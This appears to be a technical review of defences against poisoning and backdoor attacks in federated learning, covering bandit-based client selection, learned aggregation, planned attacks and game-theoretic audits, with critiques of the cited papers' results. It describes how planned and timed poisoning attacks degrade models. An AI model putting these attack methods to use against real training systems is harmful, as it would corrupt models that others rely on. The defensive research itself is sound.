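Ordinary Thompson sampling plays only the arm with the highest draw. Wan and colleagues needed many clients per round and did not want to assume the server knows how many are honest, so instead of comparing arms, they used a separate coin flip to decide whether to select each client.

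With that change, the Beta draw no longer affects a client's overall chance of selection, which they don't acknowledge. They argue that the draw encourages exploration, because a client with a short record has a wide distribution and may get a large p. But the client may just as well get a small p. Averaged over the draw, its chance of selection is B/(B + M), the same as if the server skipped the draw and used that value directly. Some exploration remains because B/(B + M) never reaches zero. If the detectors reject a client every time, its chance of selection starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one rejection and 1/4 after two. It takes part in roughly a dozen of the first 100 rounds, compared with about 95 for a client that always passes.

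The reward in this bandit is the result of the server's own check on the update. No outside signal corrects that result, so detection errors affect which clients are selected later. In the long run, a client whose updates pass a fraction q of the checks is selected in about that fraction of rounds, and its updates enter the model in about q² of all rounds. Suppose an honest client passes 70% of the time and a malicious one 60%. If both took part in every round, the server would use their updates in 70% and 60% of rounds. Under MAB-RFL, it uses them in about 49% and 36%, so the relative gap grows. If the detectors reject honest clients with unusual data more often than they reject a careful attacker, the gap grows in the attacker's favour.

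Both detectors can make such errors. One looks for sybils, which are clients under one attacker's control that send near-identical updates. It links any two updates that point in very similar directions and rejects the largest linked group. Wan and colleagues found that honest updates soon point in almost unrelated directions, even when clients hold similar data, so close agreement is suspicious. The other detector averages each client's updates over time, compresses the result to a few features, and splits the clients into two clusters. It rejects the smaller cluster unless the two clusters point in similar enough directions. A few hospitals with unusual patients could well form the smaller cluster. Whether a client is rejected also depends on which other clients the server selected in that round, and an ordinary bandit model does not allow for this.

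In one test, the attacker has half of the malicious clients copy an honest client. The sybil detector then rejects that client together with its copies. In MAB-RFL, this rejection also makes the honest client less likely to be selected in later rounds.

Scoring updates instead of the model keeps damage left over from earlier rounds from distorting the score. But it counts a poisoned update that passes the detectors as a success.

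To show why selection matters, Wan and colleagues trained a model with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, selecting ten per round. In one version the server chose the ten at random and then removed every malicious update, leaving seven honest updates on average. In the other it chose ten honest clients. The first version learned more slowly and ended with accuracy about 5% lower. The server knew who was malicious in both versions, so the experiment measures the benefit of perfect selection and does not test MAB-RFL.

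The main experiments used 50 clients with unequal data for 100 rounds. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. In the "little is enough" attack, all malicious clients send the honest average shifted slightly in every parameter. In the tailored attack, the attacker knows the honest updates and computes the most damaging update that still gets past the aggregation rule.

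| Attack | Malicious clients | Krum | Median | DnC | MAB-RFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Label flipping | 20% | 46.3% | 71.2% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| Label flipping | 48% | 26.8% | 46.4% | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| Little is enough | 20% | 56.5% | 62.9% | 72.2% | 75.7% |
| Little is enough | 48% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.6% | 73.7% |
| Tailored | 20% | 10.0% | 62.4% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
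| Tailored | 48% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 60.4% | 67.9% |

Plain averaging without an attack reached 77.0%, so MAB-RFL loses little accuracy when all clients are honest, and it still performs well when almost half of them are malicious. The claim that no attack affected it on CIFAR-10 is overstated, since the tailored attack lowered its accuracy by about nine points at 40% malicious clients. That attack was also a weaker test of MAB-RFL than the word "tailored" suggests, because the attacker optimised it against Krum and adjusted it only to get past the sybil detector.

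These results are evidence for the combination of detectors, time-averaging, rescaling and selection. Wan and colleagues did not run the same detectors with random selection, so the table doesn't show how much the bandit contributed. *Fed-BAC* (2026) does compare Thompson sampling with random selection at the same participation rate, but without attackers. It reports that Thompson sampling improved accuracy and made results more even across servers. However, the server selected eight of ten clients per round, and its estimates of the clients separated slowly.

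### Aggregation rules as arms: FedStrategist

A bandit can also choose how to combine the updates. In an earlier method called SARA, each aggregation rule is an arm, and the server picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound. SARA learns which rule does best on average but doesn't use information about the current round when choosing. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) adds information about the current round (the context), so the server can learn to use one rule when the updates agree and another when they do not.

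Their agent chooses between plain averaging, the median and Krum. The context x consists of three numbers that the server computes from the round's updates:

- the variance of their lengths, which rises if a few updates are much longer than the rest;
- the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates, which shows how far clients agree on direction;
- the length of the average update.

The agent uses LinUCB, an upper confidence bound method for contextual bandits. It assumes that each rule's expected reward is a weighted sum of the three numbers, estimates the weights θ for each rule a, and picks the rule with the highest value of

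xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

The first term is the predicted reward. The matrix Aₐ records the contexts in which the agent has used the rule, so the second term is large in conditions where it has little experience with that rule. The constant α, here 1.5, sets how much the agent explores. After the round, the reward is

reward = change in accuracy − λ × cost of the rule

The server measures accuracy on its own small validation set. Haque and colleagues set the cost at 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. They call λ a "risk tolerance" setting, which an operator can adjust to make the agent more or less cautious.

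The experiments use CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the loud attack, malicious clients multiply their updates by a factor such as five. In the stealth attack, they give their updates the average length of the honest ones, so the first number in the context is useless for spotting them. The agent's results are for λ = 0.5.

| Data and attack | Averaging | Median | Krum | Agent |
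|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal, loud | 20.17% | 27.38% | 10.00% | 28.73% |
| Moderately unequal, stealth | 39.43% | 33.25% | 21.41% | 38.82% |
| Nearly equal, loud | 43.29% | 44.39% | 39.97% | 44.31% |

Haque and colleagues conclude that the agent outperforms every fixed rule across these scenarios. Their figures show it doing so in one of the three, by 1.35 points. In the other two it comes second, behind the best rule by less than the ordinary fluctuation from round to round. Coming close to the best rule without knowing it in advance would still be useful. But Haque and colleagues describe the third test wrongly. They write that Krum is clearly the best fixed rule there and that the agent learns to follow it, whereas in the table Krum comes last, more than four points behind the agent.

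The explanation breaks down in the stealth test. Plain averaging was slightly more accurate than the agent there, but Haque and colleagues argue that averaging left its model compromised, while the agent's conservative policy protected the model at the expense of a little accuracy. Yet the agent chose plain averaging in 94% of rounds at λ = 0.5, so if averaging compromises a model, it compromised the agent's too. They report no measure of hidden damage, such as a backdoor's success rate, that could distinguish the two models. The stealth attack may also have been weak. The loud attack keeps the direction of the client's honest update and only makes it longer. The stealth attack matches the honest length, so if it also keeps the direction, its update is almost the same as an honest one.

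The risk setting, λ, did not work as Haque and colleagues describe either. They write that a higher λ makes the agent choose the robust rules, the median and Krum, more often. The formula implies the opposite, because λ multiplies the cost term, which is larger for these rules than for plain averaging. In their runs, the agent chose plain averaging in 92% of rounds at λ = 0.1 and 94% at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. They label these runs as 75 rounds long, but the percentages only fit 50, in which case 94% means 47 rounds of averaging, two of the median and one of Krum.

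The scale of the costs may explain why the setting of λ hardly mattered. If accuracy enters the reward as a fraction between 0 and 1, as it usually does in code, the net change in accuracy over a whole run cannot exceed 1. At λ = 0.1, the lowest setting, 50 rounds of the median cost 2.0 and 50 rounds of averaging cost 0.5. Averaging would therefore earn the higher total reward even if the median led to a perfect model and averaging did not improve the model at all. If accuracy enters in percentage points instead, the costs are minor at the lower settings, and averaging earns the most reward because it gained the most accuracy in this test.

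Rewarding the change in accuracy rather than its level keeps damage from earlier rounds out of the score, but the change in each round is small compared with the measurement error. In the stealth test, the agent's accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per round on average, assuming it started at the level of random guessing. On a validation set of 1,000 images, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although using the same images every round cancels part of this error when two rounds are compared.

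### Choosing whom to audit

The most recent of these bandits selects which models to audit. In decentralised federated learning, there is no server, and each participant, or node, averages its own model with those of its neighbours in a network. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026), some nodes also audit their neighbours' models. An audit runs a neighbour's model on secret test inputs and checks whether it gives oddly confident answers to meaningless input, whether small disturbances inside the model change its output, and whether a few of its neurons react unusually strongly. Auditing every neighbour in every round would take too much computation, so each auditing node has a budget.

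The node turns the three results into a reward between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the neighbour deviates from the others. It then updates a trust score Q, which starts at 0.5:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward

To decide whom to audit next, it computes

U = Q + c × √(2 ln n / N)

where N is the number of past audits of this neighbour and n is the total for all neighbours, with older audits counting for less. A neighbour that the node has not audited for a while therefore gets a higher U, however low its trust score. The node picks neighbours at random with probabilities in proportion to U, and averages only models that it has just audited and whose trust score exceeds 0.4.

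As in MAB-RFL, the reward is the defender's own judgement, and here it is relative to the other neighbours. For each of the three checks, the node divides a neighbour's distance from the median by the median distance of all audited neighbours, so at least half of the audited neighbours score 1 or more on each check. The reward is e raised to minus the sum of the three scores, so those neighbours get at most e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, which is below the trust threshold. This happens in every round, even if no neighbour is malicious, and an honest neighbour that gets a low reward has to make up for it with higher rewards in other rounds.

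Pan and Tang tested backdoors in networks of 20 nodes. Only four nodes did audits, whereas the rival defences ran on every honest node. The table shows the results when 30% of nodes were malicious, in a network where a few nodes have many links. The tasks were classifying sentences from medical abstracts and recognising traffic signs.

| Defence | Accuracy, medical text | Attack success | Accuracy, traffic signs | Attack success |
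|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.1% | 59.4% | 78.7% | 59.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 71.5% | 46.1% | 78.3% | 26.9% |
| FLAME | 62.1% | 12.1% | 73.7% | 9.9% |
| Audits, auditors placed at random | 69.1% | 28.8% | 84.2% | 12.7% |
| Audits, auditors at well-connected points | 70.7% | 9.9% | 85.0% | 4.1% |

Well-placed audits stopped most of the backdoors with little loss of accuracy. In a network where every node has the same number of links, the text backdoor succeeded less often under FLAME (7.1%) than under the audits (19.3%), but FLAME again lost accuracy.

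The bandit probably contributed little to these results. Training lasted only 15 rounds, and the auditing nodes examined 90% of their neighbours in each round, so the bandit did little more than choose which 10% to skip. Lowering the share to 80% made no consistent difference. The comparison in the table isolates the effect of where auditors are placed, and Pan and Tang did not compare their bandit with choosing neighbours at random. Auditing only 10 or 20% of neighbours over several hundred rounds would be a much better test of the bandit.

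Auditing is in principle a good use for a bandit, because inspecting a model does not change it. Pan and Tang's method loses this advantage because a node averages only the models it has just audited, so choosing which models to audit also determines what enters the node's own model.

### When a bandit is enough

Bandits need little storage or computation and are easy to start. MAB-RFL stores two counts per client, and FedStrategist fits three weights for each rule. Neither needs a simulator, a model of the attacker or any training before deployment. Both start adapting in the first round, although telling two similar rules apart can take many more. A bandit may provide all the adaptation a server needs against a crude untargeted attack that immediately lowers accuracy.

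Learning on the live model does damage that the bandit does not record. In an ordinary bandit, trying a bad arm lowers the reward for that round only. Here, trying plain averaging for one round under attack also harms later rounds, and in the one-parameter example the server observes only a tenth of that damage.

A server choosing between aggregation rules can avoid much of this because it already holds all the updates. It can apply every rule to them and test the resulting models on its validation data before choosing which one to keep. It therefore sees the immediate reward of every arm and does not need to explore. Three rules require three aggregations and three tests per round, which is practical in many deployments. The same method does not work for client selection, because a client that the server leaves out computes no update.

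Harm that the reward doesn't measure is a more serious problem, and seeing every arm's reward does not help with it. In Pan and Tang's text experiment under plain averaging, raising the share of malicious nodes from 10 to 30% increased the backdoor's success rate from 39 to 59%, while accuracy on clean data fell only from 71.5 to 71.1%. If a bandit had used accuracy as its reward, that reward would barely have changed. Plain averaging would also have earned a reward nine points higher than FLAME, although the backdoor worked about five times as often under averaging.

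Harm that shows up in the score only after a delay still misleads a bandit. *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries* (Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pretense attack", in which malicious clients behave honestly for a number of rounds before they start poisoning. Plain averaging earns good rewards during those honest rounds, so the server learns to rely on it. PoisonedFL's small, constant pushes mislead the server in a similar way.

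Adding more context does not solve this. Even if FedStrategist included the model's current accuracy or the number of rounds since the last suspicious update, the agent would still choose the rule with the best immediate reward in that situation, without considering the situation that rule leads to. Ahmed and colleagues describe their choice of aggregation rules as a contextual bandit problem, but they train the agent with Q-learning, which adds the estimated value of the next state to each reward. Their approach is therefore a method for Markov decision processes.

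## Planning across rounds: Markov decision processes

To plan for later rounds, a server needs a model of how its current choice changes the situation it faces next. The standard model is a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning good behaviour in such a process by trial and error.

### The parts of the model

Li and colleagues, the group behind *Meta Stackelberg Game*, describe federated training from the server's side with these parts:

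- The state is the current global model.
- The action is the aggregation rule for this round, together with a post-training defence.
- The transition gives the probability of each possible next state. The update formula fixes the next model once the updates are in, but chance decides which clients take part and which data they train on.
- The reward is minus the model's loss, which is its average error on the clients' data.
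- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a reward loses with each round of delay. A reward k rounds away counts γᵏ times as much as one now.

The horizon is roughly the sum of the weights, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value V of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

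V(state) = highest, over all actions, of [reward + γ × expected V(next state)]

When γ = 0, the second term is zero and the server picks the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state, as a contextual bandit does with the state as its context. The second term also does not affect the choice if actions have no influence on the next state, as bandit models assume, because the term is then the same for every action.

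"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant from the past. The global model is enough if the attacker's behaviour depends only on that model. The state must also include the round number if the attacker waits 50 rounds before poisoning, and the record of each client's conduct if the server keeps one. Li and colleagues use a Markov decision process only for a known attack that does not adapt, because an attacker that responds to the defence turns the problem into a game.

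### An example with two states

Suppose the global model is either clean or poisoned, and the server chooses between plain averaging and filtering in each round.

| State | Rule | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Averaging | 1.0 | Poisoned with probability 0.1, otherwise clean |
| Clean | Filtering | 0.9 | Clean |
| Poisoned | Averaging | 0.35 | Poisoned |
| Poisoned | Filtering | 0.30 | Clean with probability 0.1, otherwise poisoned |

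Averaging gives a higher immediate reward in both states, so a myopic server always averages, even if it can observe the current state. The model stays clean for ten rounds on average, and the server receives 0.35 in every round after that. Over 100 rounds from a clean start, its expected total reward is 41.5. A server that always filters receives 0.9 per round, or 90 in total.

How far ahead must the server look before filtering a clean model pays? Let D be the value of the clean state minus the value of the poisoned one. Averaging gains 0.1 now, but with probability 0.1 it costs the server D from the next round on. Filtering is therefore at least as good if

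γ × 0.1 × D ≥ 0.1, that is, γD ≥ 1

To find D, suppose the server filters in both states. A clean model then earns 0.6 more in the present round, and the model is still poisoned in the next round with probability 0.9. This gives

D = 0.6 + 0.9γD, so D = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9γ)

Putting this into γD ≥ 1 gives 0.6γ ≥ 1 − 0.9γ, so filtering is worthwhile once γ reaches 2/3. At γ = 2/3, D is 1.5, and filtering a poisoned model loses 0.05 now but gains 0.1 × γD = 0.1 later. Filtering is therefore worthwhile in both states, as assumed.

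A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to a horizon of three rounds, so the server does not need to look far ahead here. When γ is between 5/11 and 2/3, the best policy is to average while the model is clean and filter once it is poisoned. Under this policy, the model is clean in half the rounds in the long run, and the server earns an average reward of 0.65 per round. Below 5/11, the myopic policy is best.

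Planning does not always favour caution. If averaging poisons the model with probability p and filtering repairs it with probability q, the same steps give the condition

γ ≥ 0.1 / (0.6p + 0.1(1 − q))

In the phone deployment that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, the server selects a malicious client in about one round in 200. With p = 1/200 and q still 0.1, the right-hand side is above 1, so no discount factor makes it worthwhile to filter a clean model. Averaging while the model is clean and filtering while it is poisoned yields 0.967 a round, compared with 0.9 for constant filtering. But if repair takes 100 rounds on average instead of ten, constant filtering is worthwhile again once γ reaches 0.98.

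### What an attacker gains by planning

An attacker faces the same kind of problem, since an attack that achieves little now may make later attacks more effective. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) compares myopic and planned attacks outside federated learning. The victim is a program that sorts data points into two clusters and adjusts its model after each point. The attacker can alter each point, and its objective penalizes both the size of the alteration and the model's distance from the attacker's target.

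Over 500 steps, the total discounted cost was 3,643 without an attack and 3,372 for a myopic attacker, who minimised each step's cost separately. An attacker who planned 100 steps ahead reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all future data. One data point moved the model by at most 1% of the distance between them, so a large alteration gave the myopic attacker almost no benefit. The planner accepted the cost of large alterations early on, after which small ones were enough to hold the model in place.

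*Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022) models the poisoning of a federated system as a Markov decision process. The state is the global model and the malicious clients the server has selected, and the action is the set of updates those clients send. The reward at each step is the rise in the model's loss, with no discount. These rises add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, so damage that honest clients repair before training ends adds nothing to the attacker's total reward. The attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and settings but not the honest clients' data, and learns a policy in a simulator.

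The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and selected 10 per round for 1,000 rounds. On MNIST, the planned attack began at round 100. Under Krum, accuracy quickly fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Under a clipped median, which clips update norms before taking the median, it fell to around 50% on average. Three earlier attacks did less harm, although two of them used the honest clients' updates.

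In one comparison, the server happened to select five malicious clients around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. It soon recovered under the myopic attacks but stayed low under the planned one. Li, Sun and Zheng attribute this difference mainly to planning. That is plausible, but the attacks also constructed their updates differently, so this comparison isolates the effect of the planning horizon less well than the clustering experiment does.

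The attack remained strong with eight malicious clients out of 100, but with seven, neither it nor the earlier attacks did significant damage. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the attack had little effect on FLTrust if the server's root data were representative and secret. Accuracy fell to about 50% if the attacker could see the root data. If the root data over-represented one class, the attack did considerable damage even when the attacker could not see them, though its effect was unstable.

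### Planning with an inaccurate simulator

An attacker or server that learns its policy in a simulator performs worse wherever the simulator is wrong. In the two-state example, a far-sighted server that estimates the risk of poisoning at 1/200 when the true risk is 1/10 averages updates while the model is clean, and so earns 0.65 a round instead of 0.9.

Li, Sun and Zheng derive a limit on this loss for the attacker. They compare the best policy for the real system with the policy that is best in the simulator, and run both on the real system. The difference in total reward is at most

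2Hεδ × [(L + Lᵥ) × L_z × η + 2L]

Here H is the number of rounds, ε the share of honest clients and η the learning rate. The simulator's error, δ, is the largest Wasserstein distance between its data and any honest client's data. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. The constants L and L_z limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change, and Lᵥ limits how fast the value of a state can change as the model changes.

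Because δ covers every honest client, it stays large when clients hold very different data, even if the simulator matches their average well. These differences give operators some protection against an attack planned in a simulator, but they also make a server's own simulator less reliable.

The assumptions differ greatly from the experimental conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is not true of neural networks. The server must use plain averaging and include every client in every round, and each honest client must train on one example at a time. The experiments used neural networks, robust aggregation rules and client sampling.

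The mathematics also has two problems. First, the bound on the loss as printed grows in proportion to H, even if the learning rate shrinks as training gets longer, because the final term, 2L, is not multiplied by the learning rate. Li, Sun and Zheng conclude that the loss grows with the square root of H in that case. Second, the proof implies that any two global models move closer together in each round by at least the malicious share of clients. This cannot be right, because the models barely move when the learning rate is near zero. Correcting this error makes Lᵥ larger, though the bound remains proportional to δ.

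Zhang, Zhu and Lessard give a bound that does not require convexity. If the simulated and true data distributions differ by d in total probability, and no step costs more than C, the planner loses at most

γCd / (1 − γ)²

The largest possible total cost is C/(1 − γ). With d = 0.01, the bound is 9% of that maximum for γ = 0.9 and 99% for γ = 0.99, where it guarantees almost nothing. Planning further ahead therefore requires a more accurate simulator.

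### A server that learns how to aggregate

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, have the server learn a policy for weighting clients. Their method, AdaAggRL, relies on the observation that an honest client trains on the same data throughout. The server makes a rough reconstruction of the training data behind each update and checks whether it stays consistent. The state consists of four scores for each selected client:

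- how well the reconstructed data explain the update;
- how similar they are to the client's previous reconstruction;
- how similar they are to the average over all selected clients;
- how similar the client's previous reconstruction is to that average.

The action consists of five numbers: a weight for each score and a threshold. The server computes a weighted total for each client, drops clients whose total is too far below the highest, and combines the rest in proportion to their totals. Clients it has often dropped before count for less. The reward is the fall in the global model's loss, and the discount factor is 0.99.

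Wang and colleagues trained this policy against a fixed version of Li, Sun and Zheng's attack. The attack had already been trained against a provisional version of the defence, but it did not adapt to the final one. Because the attack is fixed, the attacker is part of the environment and the server's problem is a Markov decision process.

The table gives accuracy after 500 rounds with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The Fang attack is myopic, and the "learned" attack is by Li, Sun and Zheng.

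| Rule | CIFAR-10, Fang | CIFAR-10, learned | Unequal MNIST, Fang | Unequal MNIST, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72.8% | 9.0% | 92.6% | 15.6% |
| Median | 10.2% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 15.6% |
| Norm clipping | 13.9% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 49.0% |
| Clipped median | 60.5% | 11.5% | 92.0% | 42.5% |
| FLTrust | 73.1% | 64.5% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| AdaAggRL | 75.8% | 75.3% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

AdaAggRL was the only method that lost almost no accuracy under the learned attack. Nearly all the other methods' results under that attack are exact multiples of 1/32 or 1/200, which suggests Wang and colleagues measured them on very few test images. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points on 200 images and 9 points on 32. Most of the gaps in the table are much larger than these errors.

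The results show that the four scores can expose these attackers, but not that planning helped. Wang and colleagues found that removing some of the scores made training slower or less stable. They did not compare the learned weights with fixed ones, or a discount factor of 0.99 with one of zero. A contextual bandit using the same scores might have done as well.

The method also depends on malicious clients being erratic, and it was tested only against four model poisoning attacks. A client that trains on the same mislabelled examples in every round would look consistent. Its data would differ from the average, but so would the data of some honest clients, such as a hospital for rare diseases. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also craft updates that keep the reconstructed data stable.

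Reconstructing clients' data is also in tension with the purpose of federated learning, although Wang and colleagues keep the reconstructions too coarse to show recognisable images. The method cannot work under secure aggregation.

### When interference does most harm

In federated reinforcement learning, the clients jointly train a policy instead of a classifier. Each client practises a task, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, and sends the server an update based on what happened. The task is a Markov decision process, separate from the server's problem of choosing a defence. An attacker can therefore choose when to interfere within the task, as well as in which rounds.

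Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, tested how much this timing matters. Ten of the 30 clients were malicious, and the server used FedPG-BR, a robust rule designed for this kind of training. In the landing task, they varied only when interference occurred and kept the method of constructing malicious updates fixed.

| Moments of interference | Share of all moments | Drop in final score |
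|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 36.7 |
| Random | 15% | 50.0 |
| Random | 5.7% | 92.0 |
| When the policy was least certain | about 5.7% | 148.2 |

A policy is uncertain when it gives several actions nearly equal probability, so a small change in its parameters can change what it does. When Zheng and Chen disturbed the parameters slightly, behaviour changed over six times as much at uncertain moments as at others. Interfering at every moment may have done the least harm because each malicious update had to be the same length as an honest one, and the attacker used much of that length on moments where interfering made little difference.

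Good timing did not always make the attack more harmful. Over three versions of the landing task, interference at uncertain moments lowered the score by 219 points on average, compared with 116 at random moments, but in one version random timing did more harm (198 points against 148). The effect also depended on the aggregation rule and the task. With plain averaging over all 30 clients, the attacked landing policies scored 57 points higher than the clean ones, while in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the same attack lowered the score by 351 points. Each figure comes from only three runs, so some of this variation may be noise.

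These results mean that a server cannot reliably estimate harm by counting how often a client misbehaves. Zheng and Chen tried a defence that collects evidence against clients over many rounds. It flagged about 98% of malicious updates, but the remaining harm still exceeded the limit they had set in advance, and the defence also rejected 23 to 32% of honest updates.

Well-timed interference can still fail. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, prove that their method converges to the optimal value function even if a small fraction of clients behave arbitrarily, which includes timing their interference well, provided that all clients face the same decision problem. The method needs a nearly constant number of communication rounds, so an attacker has few opportunities to build on earlier interference. This does not conflict with Zheng and Chen's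 results, because a third of their clients were malicious.

### What a compressed state leaves out

The network that Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 11 million parameters, far too many for a policy to learn from in a few hundred rounds. Practical methods therefore replace the model with a summary. With ten clients per round, AdaAggRL's state is 40 numbers. The attacker in Li, Sun and Zheng's main experiments sees one layer of the network and the number of malicious clients selected, and FedStrategist uses three numbers. A summary is inadequate when it is the same for two situations that call for different actions.

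AdaAggRL's state omits how often the server has dropped each client, even though this history affects how much the client counts. Two rounds with the same scores and actions can therefore produce different models. Adding one number per client would fix this. The state also omits the round number, so the policy cannot learn to filter more strictly just before the operator releases the model.

*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (2023), an earlier version of Li and colleagues' work, defined a state that includes whether each selected client is malicious. A real server cannot observe this, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which it acts on beliefs about the hidden part of the state and updates them as evidence comes in.

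The two-state example shows how much a server can gain from seeing the hidden part of the state. With p = 1/200 and q = 0.1, a server that sees the state earns a reward of 0.967 a round. A server that cannot see it and picks between the two rules at random with fixed probabilities earns at most about 0.92. In this example the server could work out the state from its reward, but a reward based on accuracy would not reveal a backdoor.

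In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, Palit (2025), the server maintains a belief about each client's honesty based on three signals: the update's direction, its length and its effect on validation accuracy. A neural network then estimates the long-term value of raising, lowering or keeping each client's trust score, with a discount factor of 0.9. The tests used backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 over 50 rounds, with five of ten clients selected per round. Palit then removed signals to see how much they mattered.

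| Signals available | Accuracy | Attack success | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.3% | 42.8% | 0.55 |
| Direction and length | 62.4% | 45.4% | 0.48 |
| Direction only | 62.2% | 47.0% | 0.48 |

The detection score is the probability that a malicious client looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Palit concludes that the signals hardly affect accuracy but do affect robustness. The accuracy figures support the first claim, but the second is less certain because the differences in attack success are no larger than the 4 to 6 point variation between runs.

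Palit also credits the defence's robustness to evidence that builds up over many rounds, but in the main experiment the detection score fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.50 in the last, while the backdoor's success rose from 1% to 43%. Accuracy rose from 19% to 62% over the same rounds. The policy's reward also depends on the backdoor's success and on whether the server penalised the right clients, and a server can know these two things only in a simulation.

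Compressing an attacker's actions can make a defence look safer than it is. Li, Sun and Zheng trained a network with only 28 parameters, few enough for an attacker to choose every number in its updates. Under the clipped median, an attacker who controlled just two settings reduced accuracy from 100% to 88%, and one who chose all 28 numbers reduced it to 69%. Under FLTrust, when the attacker knew the root data, the two-setting attack had no effect, but the 28-number attack again reduced accuracy to 69%.

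## Games between server and attacker

A Markov decision process suits an attack that stays fixed, but a real attacker may study the finished defence and then change the attack. The server then has to compare defences by how well each performs after the attacker's response to it, and game theory provides models for this comparison.

### Best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among fixed options at random with set probabilities. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses.

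In simultaneous play, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower observes it and plays a best response.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) models a game in which the server decides whether to defend and the attacker simultaneously decides whether to attack. The attacker's reward is the probability that the attack succeeds, and the server's is the reduction in that probability. Each player's payoff is its reward minus a deduction for attacking or defending. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 against an undefended server and 0.2 against a defended one, and the deduction is 0.4 for attacking and 0.1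 for defending. If the server always defends, the attacker does better not to attack. The server then does better not to defend, which makes attacking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the server defends with probability 2/3 and the attacker attacks with probability 1/6.

With these payoffs, the server gains nothing by deterring an attacker, because there is then no attack whose success it could reduce. Yet deterrence is the main reason to commit to a defence in advance.

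### Committing to a random defence

Suppose the server can audit a client after using its update. The audit reduces the server's payoff by 2 and comes too late to undo any damage, but if the server finds poisoning, it bans the account. Each cell gives the server's payoff and then the client's.

| | Client stays honest | Client poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Server does not audit | 10, 0 | 4, 3 |
| Server audits | 8, 0 | 2, −3 |

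When the server and client move simultaneously, the server's payoff is 2 higher if it doesn't audit, whatever the client does. The server therefore never audits, the client poisons, and the server gets 4. If the server can commit to auditing every time, the client stays honest and the server gets 8.

The server does even better by auditing at random. If it audits with probability q, poisoning earns the client 3(1 − q) − 3q = 3 − 6q on average, which is negative once q exceeds 1/2. With q just above 1/2, the client stays honest and the server gets almost 9. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an abstract game with the same structure. The leader gets 1 in simultaneous play, 2 from the best fixed commitment and up to 2.5 from a random one.

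The client must know the probability of an audit but not the result of the draw. A client that knew in advance which rounds had an audit would poison in all the others, and the server would average only 6.

The same applies to a server that picks its aggregation rule at random. In *MixTailor* (2022), the server draws a rule from a pool with equal probability in every round, so an attacker who knows the pool still cannot tailor its updates to the rule in use. If the game is zero-sum, the server neither gains nor loses by announcing its probabilities. Announcing a fixed rule can hurt the server, much as announcing "rock" hurts a player in Conitzer's example of rock-paper-scissors.

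Choosing a rule at random works only if enough of the rules in the pool resist the attack, a condition that *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) makes precise. In simplified form, suppose a resistant rule improves the model by at least a, and a rule that the attack defeats worsens it by at most b. If the server picks a resistant rule with probability p, the model is sure to improve on average when pa > (1 − p)b, that is, p > b/(a + b). If a defeated rule does four times as much harm as a resistant rule does good, p must exceed 80%. If the server draws equally from three rules and the attack defeats one, p is only about 67%. Adding a weak rule for variety can therefore make the defence worse.

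### When commitment is credible

Announcing the audits does not by itself deter poisoning, because once the client has decided to stay honest, the server can raise its payoff by 2 by skipping the audit, and a client that expects this will poison. The server needs a way to commit to the audits, such as public code that it cannot quietly change or a reputation for carrying them out.

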